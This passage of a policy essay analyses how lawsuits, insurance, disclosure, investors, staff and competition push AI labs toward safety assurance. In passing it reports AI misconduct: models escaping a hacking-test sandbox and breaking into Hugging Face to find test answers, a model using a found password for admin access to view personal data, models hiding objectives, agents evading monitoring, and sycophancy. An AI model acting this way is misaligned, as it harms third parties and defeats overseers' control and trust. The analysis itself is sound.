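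Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Settlements like these compensate families but set no legal precedent, and because the terms are secret, other labs don't learn what an unsafe chatbot costs. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (1 December 2026) described the families in the San Francisco cases as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

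State governments may have an easier task. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. Under consumer protection law, a state can often win by showing that a company misled people, without proving that the product caused a particular death. It can also usually seek a penalty for each violation. A penalty of $10,000 for each of 100,000 misled users would total $1bn, far more than the fines in the state AI laws.

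### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new AI models. The complaint relies on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own warnings that their technology might one day destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

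The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the practices they object to, such as building AI that improves itself and trying to build superintelligence. The law doesn't require them to wait for a catastrophe and then prove who caused it. But private groups suing under it must show that they have already lost money or property, and a judge may hesitate to ban an activity that California's legislature chose to regulate in SB 53.

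No court had ruled on the complaint when Bot Mutiny described it the next day. A complete halt seems unlikely. But if the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the groups could demand internal safety documents, which might help other claimants.

### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union has decided by legislation that software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and makes several changes that help claimants:

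- The directive covers AI systems that people use over the internet as well as programs they install.
- A developer that still controls its software, for instance through updates, can be liable for defects that appear after the sale.
- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
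- A developer stays fully liable for a defect even if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm.

The third and fourth changes would help someone harmed by a model whose workings only its developer can study. But the directive lets only individuals claim, not businesses, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. It also excludes pure information, so developers may argue that a chatbot's answers are closer to the contents of a book than to a faulty machine.

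In most countries, a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A lab might use this defence to excuse failures that existing alignment tests can't detect.

CSIS doubts that the reform will change much, because the original 1985 directive produced few successful claims and many of its limits remain. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

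### Alignment or content filters?

So far, these cases have put more pressure on labs to control what chatbots say than to find out what models might do. A lab can respond to most of them with filters, age checks, crisis referrals, and faster suspension of dangerous users, none of which shows whether a model would deceive its developer.

The states also cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people to keep them using ChatGPT. If training rewards a model for pleasing people, it may learn to confirm their delusions, and a filter for forbidden topics won't fix that. The lab has to change the training and test how the model behaves in long conversations. This is alignment work, though a lab could stop a model from flattering users without discovering other ways in which it was misaligned.

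Some of the suits also mention AI agents that act against people's wishes. The states cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their safety restrictions switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that contained them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

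Hugging Face itself would have some advantages in court. The attacker's identity is known, OpenAI has logs of what its agents did, and no human criminal came between the model and the victim. But CSIS reports that the models touched no customer data, so the damages might be small, and the usual limit on negligence claims for purely financial losses could apply here too. A lab worried about such claims would probably start by isolating its tests better, which is cheaper than making the model trustworthy.

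Liability can also discourage labs from looking for problems. The states use warnings from whistleblowers and internal watchdogs to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. A worrying result from an alignment test could be used the same way. Trout points out that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, without making anyone safer. Failing to test can also be negligent, but courts tend to compare a company's precautions with those of its industry. A lab that tests at least as much as its rivals may therefore be fairly safe in court, even if they all test too little.

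### When the damage exceeds a lab's assets

An AI catastrophe could do more damage than any company could pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, notes in AI Frontiers that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn. If a lab's model helped someone start a similar pandemic, the lab would go bankrupt and no court could get the victims full compensation.

Trout studied a smaller disaster, with a liability of $20bn, and concluded that being judgment-proof is not the main problem for the largest developers. That sum is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller labs such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because their survival might depend on whether investors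 would put in more money after an accident. These figures date from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were smaller.

For the major developers, Trout thinks other problems matter more:

- Competition. Some executives believe that the first company to build superhuman AI could decide humanity's future. Start-ups also need fast growth to keep their investors, so falling behind can seem a more immediate danger than a rare catastrophe.
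- Research spillovers. Rivals can often copy the results of a lab's safety research.
- Overconfidence. The lab that is willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

To support this view, Trout offers a thought experiment. He doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. He also cites reports of labs rushing their safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. None of this measures how much each problem contributes.

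Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, although he says it did not fund this research. The finding doesn't obviously serve AIUC's interests, because insolvency is the usual argument for compulsory insurance and Trout had previously treated it as the main problem. But he still concludes that compulsory insurance would help, for other reasons.

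Weil puts more weight on insolvency, and the disagreement is partly about the size of the accident. Alphabet would pay for $20bn of harm in full, so the risk of insolvency can't explain any carelessness on its part. No lab could pay for $16tn of harm, and a $20bn insurance policy would cover only about 0.1% of it. In both cases, any improvement in safety would have to come mainly from what insurers require labs to do before an accident.

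### What insurers cover in 2026

Most companies' ordinary insurance was written before insurers thought much about AI and may cover it by default, but that is starting to change. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may not use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

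Insurers have reason to be cautious because they can't easily see how a customer uses AI, and past losses are a poor guide to future ones. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812 when it gave a passenger false information, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright case. Above all, one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

A few specialists sell AI cover. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with a customer and pays if the system performs worse. Armilla covers losses from false or inaccurate output, up to $25m per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50m. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, explains that AIUC also develops standards and audits, so that a company has to adopt certain safeguards to get insured. All three work or consult for AIUC. Such standards can improve ordinary products, but a model's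 alignment is much harder to check than an error rate.

AI labs can buy little insurance compared with the claims they face. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement, which it is paying from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it has no independent reason to challenge the parent's decisions.

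Like other software sellers, labs limit their liability in their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap doesn't bind third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI.

### Compulsory insurance

In July 2026 Weil proposed that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess labs using each model's training compute, its test results and how widely people use it. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger another assessment. Unlike the independent verification organisations in some American bills, an insurer would lose its own money if it approved a dangerous lab.

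A lack of past losses need not stop insurers from covering AI labs. Insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had much of an accident record. They can set a high price when they are unsure of the risk, and Weil expects this to reward labs that make their risks easier to assess. But a high price encourages better alignment only if the insurer can tell which lab's models are better aligned. If even specialist evaluators can't do this reliably, insurers may charge by company size, as cyber insurers did.

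The price might not matter much to a large lab anyway. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a policy covering a few hundred million dollars would cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and that few insurers would offer much more than $500m. At 10%, a $500m policy would cost $50m a year. A 20% discount for good evidence of alignment would save the lab $10m a year, while a week's delay would cost the $20bn lab in the previous section's example $38m.

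Refusing cover would be a much stronger threat. If a lab could not legally operate without insurance, its insurer could insist on secure test environments or close monitoring of agents, and the lab would have to comply or find another insurer. Competition between insurers could weaken these conditions, as it did in cyber insurance. Trout notes that cyber insurers still priced their risks fairly well, since they paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims in 2017 despite two enormous attacks. This shows that the insurers made money, but it isn't evidence that they made their customers safer.

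The design of the law would therefore matter a great deal. Trout warns against requiring many companies to buy about $100m of general cover, because insurers would give each one little attention and exclude catastrophes. He would instead require only the few leading labs to insure, with at least $2bn of catastrophe cover each, and would ban captive insurers. An insurer with that much at stake in each lab would have good reason to inspect it closely. Making each lab pay part of any loss would limit moral hazard.

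Insurers also have a poor record with disasters they haven't imagined, such as the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because such disasters would bankrupt the insurer too. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor the worst dangers. He also argues that the precautions against insurable accidents, such as better containment, are largely the same as those that prevent catastrophes. That seems right for break-ins during tests, but less so for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm.

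### A mutual owned by the labs

Commercial insurers may refuse to sell $2bn of catastrophe cover. Trout therefore suggests that governments encourage the labs to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. If the labs refused, governments could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

If a mutual insurer had five equal members, a $2bn claim against one lab would cost each of them $400m, so every lab would have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. The mutual could help with the shortage of expertise by borrowing the labs' engineers as inspectors. It could also pay for safety research that no single lab wants to fund, because all the members would share the benefits.

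Unlike the first nuclear operators, AI labs compete for customers, so they would share the oil industry's worries about trade secrets and antitrust law. They could also agree to enforce safety standards leniently against one another. Under a negligence rule, a mutual insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping those standards low, because courts often judge each company by what the others do. Trout therefore prefers strict liability.

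CSIS adds that thousands of businesses may build the same AI model into their products. A mutual insurer could inspect labs much as nuclear inspectors visit plants, but it would have more trouble tracing the damage after an accident. CSIS suggests that the government pay part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. This would make cover easier to buy, but it could weaken the labs' incentive to prevent accidents unless they kept a large share of the risk.

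### Punitive damages for near misses

A lab can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so Weil wants courts to act on smaller accidents that the lab can pay for. If such an accident might have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages large enough to make the lab take that risk into account.

Suppose a reckless practice has a chance *q* of causing a near miss that ends up in court, and a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with damage *L* that nobody can collect. To make the lab face the full expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive damages *D* must satisfy

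*qD* = *pL*, or *D* = *pL*/*q*.

If *q* is 1%, *p* is 0.01% and *L* is $1tn, the court should award $10bn. A large lab might be able to pay this, and the prospect of having to do so would give it a reason to prevent catastrophes as well as near misses. Insurers would not need to price the risk in advance, and moral hazard would be limited because some states, including California, don't let companies insure against punitive damages.

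A court would have to estimate *p*, which would be difficult. If one expert put it at 0.001% and another at 0.1%, the right award would be anywhere from $1bn to $100bn. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, although courts can consider harm that might have happened. If a near miss did $10m of damage, a $10bn award would be a thousand times the compensation.

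Labs would also have more reason to hide near misses. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but it might have been less forthcoming if the admission could have cost it billions. Courts could award lower damages against companies that report promptly, but the reduction would have to be large enough to make reporting worthwhile.

### Safe harbours

Under a safe harbour, a lab that meets an approved standard gets protection from some lawsuits. California's failed SB 813 would have worked this way. The protection could give a lab a reason to pay for assurance even where fines are small, and insurers would not have to price some unpredictable claims.

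A safe harbour would also give the lab little legal reason to do more than the standard required. If a new test could reveal a dangerous flaw but the standard didn't require it, a protected lab would gain little in court by running it. Weil objects to safe harbours for this reason. A weaker version would treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but let claimants show that the lab knew of a danger the standard had missed. This would keep some pressure on the lab to go beyond the standard, though the lab would also value the protection less.

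## Customers, investors, staff and rivals of AI labs

AI labs need customers, investors and staff, and any of these groups could insist on evidence of alignment, even without a new law or a successful lawsuit. Competition from other labs mostly discourages labs from providing it.

### How a lab earns back its safety spending

Many companies build a lab's AI into their own products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to study who then pays for safety. One example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such mistakes, through lost reputation or fines, but the lab can charge them more for a safer AI. Events happen in this order:

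1. The lab decides how much to spend on safety.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the lab.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do itself.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

An agency's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the lab uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the lab's data suits the agency's work less well than the agency's own. *b* is the cost of the accidents that more data could prevent, β measures how quickly data prevents them, and *a* covers everything else.

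Suppose $6m of safety work by the lab would save each of ten agencies $1m. The work is worth doing, since it saves $10m in total. But if the lab and each agency split the gain equally, the lab can raise each fee by only $500,000. It would collect $5m and lose $1m, so it doesn't do the work. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the $1m shortfall, but each negotiates alone. With twenty agencies, the lab would collect $10m and do the work.

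Competition gives each agency another reason to spend on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Tsoy finds that agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch. But competition also shrinks each agency's sales and profits. Adding competitors can reduce the total safety work behind each chatbot, until there are enough agencies to make more spending worthwhile for the lab.

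In this model, moving liability from the agencies to the lab would change nothing if total liability stayed the same, because the lab would pass the cost on in its fees.

### What the model leaves out

The formula counts only accidents that cost the agency money. If a criminal used the agency's chatbot to defraud a stranger and nobody fined or sued the agency, the formula would omit the fraud. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and concentrates on small errors that become rarer as training data grows. Bad legal advice may follow that pattern, but a model that conceals its aims might not improve so smoothly.

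The agencies also know how safe the lab's AI is before they negotiate, whereas real customers mostly don't. The history of commercial software suggests that customers won't pay extra for safety they can't see.

### What buyers choose

Many American companies are choosing Chinese AI models whose weights anyone can download. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* describes a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The chairs found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash liked these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. In Tsoy's model, a free alternative forces a lab to lower its fees but doesn't change how much it spends on safety, if the lab stays in business. Companies that switch to the free alternative lose the benefit of the lab's safety work and don't fully replace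 it themselves.

Buyers also respond quickly to how capable models are. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slow growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to companies adopting AI, and that insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' checks could turn customers' worry about risk into pressure on developers. They note that some AI sellers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's losses, so a seller can offer one without producing any evidence about its model.

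Large companies commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's security controls. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025 under ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. These documents cover a company's procedures and provide little evidence about whether its models are aligned. There is hardly any public evidence that customers require proof of alignment before they buy, although most large contracts are private and some may require more than these documents.

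### Governments as customers

A government could ask for such evidence in its contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each. An audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels costs $1m or more, and a lab would pay that to win a contract of that size.

A lab would not delay a major product for the same contract. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or $200m in just over a day. Government purchasing would have more influence if contractors, hospitals and banks copied the government's requirements.

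A purchasing rule would achieve little if agencies waived it to save money, as they did with the Orange Book. The government would also need its own experts to check the evidence, like those the Paris metro operator had, and a test that a lab couldn't pass just by adding paperwork to its standard product.

So far the American government has used its purchasing power mainly to press a lab to loosen its restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Those could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but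 a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### What investors learn

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. To do this, a company must file an S-1 with the SEC, which describes its finances, management and main risks. If the S-1 contains an important falsehood or omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company, even if the mistake was innocent. After listing, the company must publish audited accounts every year and update investors every quarter.

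Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether it is accurate. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It includes these warnings:

- AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
- Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.
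- Abilities may advance faster than Anthropic can develop and test safety measures.
- The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

The filing also describes the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information.

These admissions are unusually frank, but disclosure puts only limited pressure on a lab. A company that has warned investors about a danger has met its duty to them whether or not it reduces the danger. The warning also helps it in court, because investors can't easily claim that it deceived them. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

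The duty should do more to stop labs from exaggerating how safe they are. Anthropic's first IPO price range valued it at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026). If its shares fell by 10% from that value after it admitted to a false claim about safety, investors would lose about $140bn and could sue to recover some of it. By comparison, California's largest fine for a misleading statement is $1m. A listed lab therefore has good reason to check its safety claims before publishing them, or to make fewer of them.

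### Would investors pay for safety?

Tomei and colleagues describe how investors might value an AI company with the formula

risk-adjusted value = *E* − λσ,

where *E* is the expected return, σ measures how uncertain it is, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a reckless lab offers an expected $10bn with σ = $6bn, and a careful one offers $9bn with σ = $2bn. If λ is 0.5, the reckless lab is worth $7bn and the careful one $8bn. If λ is 0.1, as it might be during a boom, the reckless lab is worth $9.4bn and the careful one $8.8bn.

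*E* includes only the investor's own returns, so it again leaves out harm to strangers unless the company has to pay for it. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose far more from an AI catastrophe than its stake in one lab, so it might want more caution than the lab's other owners.

Outside shareholders would have trouble dictating how much Anthropic spends on safety. The founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance profit against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. These arrangements protect managers from shareholders who want less spent on safety, and equally from shareholders who want more.

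### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

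| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 November | Anthropic sets a price range of $70–78 a share |
| 17 November | It signals a price at the top of the range or higher |
| 18 November | Critics publish the statement |
| 19 November | Trading begins, after a sale at $83. The shares close at $97.17 |

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The sale raised $81.3bn, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. The statement had no visible effect on the price.

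This is weak evidence that investors ignore safety in general. The statement came after most of them had decided whether to buy, and it repeated criticisms they could already have read. Its signatories also disagreed with one another. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they included Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to develop faster. But the studies of corporate fines would predict this result, since the statement was mainly about harm to the public and gave customers no new reason to leave.

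### What staff can do

A lab's employees can see evidence that customers and investors can't, and they have power over the lab because they are hard to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees used that power by threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed for not being candid with it. Altman returned within days.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal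 use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

Axios did not say what share of employees held these views, and employees do not all want the same thing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that includes both people hoping to profit from the share sale and effective altruists, members of a movement that has long worried about AI. Someone with $5m of shares would lose $500,000 if a long delay cut the price by 10%. Employees who leave in protest also give up their influence, and the lab may replace them with people who worry less.

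### OpenAI's dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside evaluator, was part of his job, and that the company had objected to how he did it.

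The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A lab has to protect its secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from speaking frankly. The three researchers said in a letter that the company's messages about the case had already discouraged disagreement over safety.

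That would also make outside assurance less reliable, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. Later the same month, METR reported that it had found several ways for OpenAI's internal agents to avoid monitoring. Finding them required three weeks of deep access.

### Why a race punishes the careful lab

Suppose two labs would each earn $10bn from their next models. Either can pay $1bn for thorough assurance, or skip it and release early. A lab that rushes while its rival waits takes $4bn of the rival's profit. Each lab that rushes also costs both of them an expected $2bn, because an accident could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. Their profits in billions of dollars are then:

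| | Lab B pays for assurance | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pays for assurance** | A: 9, B: 9 | A: 3, B: 12 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A: 12, B: 3 | A: 6, B: 6 |

Each lab earns $3bn more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and earn $6bn each, although each would earn $9bn if both paid for assurance. A law that fined any lab more than $3bn for rushing would make both pay for assurance. The table leaves out harm to the public, so even the labs' best joint outcome could involve too little care.

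The result depends heavily on how much business a careful lab loses. A lab that rushes saves $1bn and gains whatever business it takes from its rival, but adds $2bn to its own expected losses. If customer loyalty kept that gain below $1bn, each lab would do better to pay for assurance even if the other didn't.

Labs also compete repeatedly, so one could offer to be careful for as long as its rival was. It would need to know whether the rival was being careful, which it could learn from a trustworthy audit.

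### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. The new policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and provisions for risk reports and outside reviews. Anthropic thus gave up the promise that could have cost it the most while keeping cheaper forms of assurance.

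The case for this change is that a careful lab that stops alone leaves less careful ones in the lead, and loses money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. But every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. A promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive provides little assurance.

A long pause would hurt Anthropic financially. It has committed to buy $895.4bn of computing power, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 filing as saying that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its own research.

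### Could the labs agree to slow down?

An agreement between labs would solve the problem in the table, but antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to. If two airlines agreed to fly fewer planes, passengers would pay more, and a court could view an agreement between labs to delay their models in a similar way. The labs may not be able to defend it by saying they meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its argument that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

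In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed on something, since a lab may slow down on its own and several leaders may express the same opinion.

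A waiver would remove some of the legal risk, but it could also give the largest labs cover to hold back products, raise prices or set standards that smaller rivals couldn't meet. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make clear that labs may share test results and warn one another about dangerous flaws. Courts are less likely to object to these practices than to a joint delay. A law that required every lab to wait would avoid the antitrust problem altogether.

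### Labs that gave something up

Labs sometimes accept disadvantages that their rivals avoid. Anthropic lost federal business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

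Moonshot had a reason to act before release, because it planned to publish the model's weights. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone with a copy can remove safeguards added on top. Moonshot also seems to have lost little business through the sacrifice. Most customers don't need an AI that can attack computers, and by 3 December the model led all open-weight models on a general index of AI progress run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Even on the hacking test, it scored far above Moonshot's previous model, which scored 33%.
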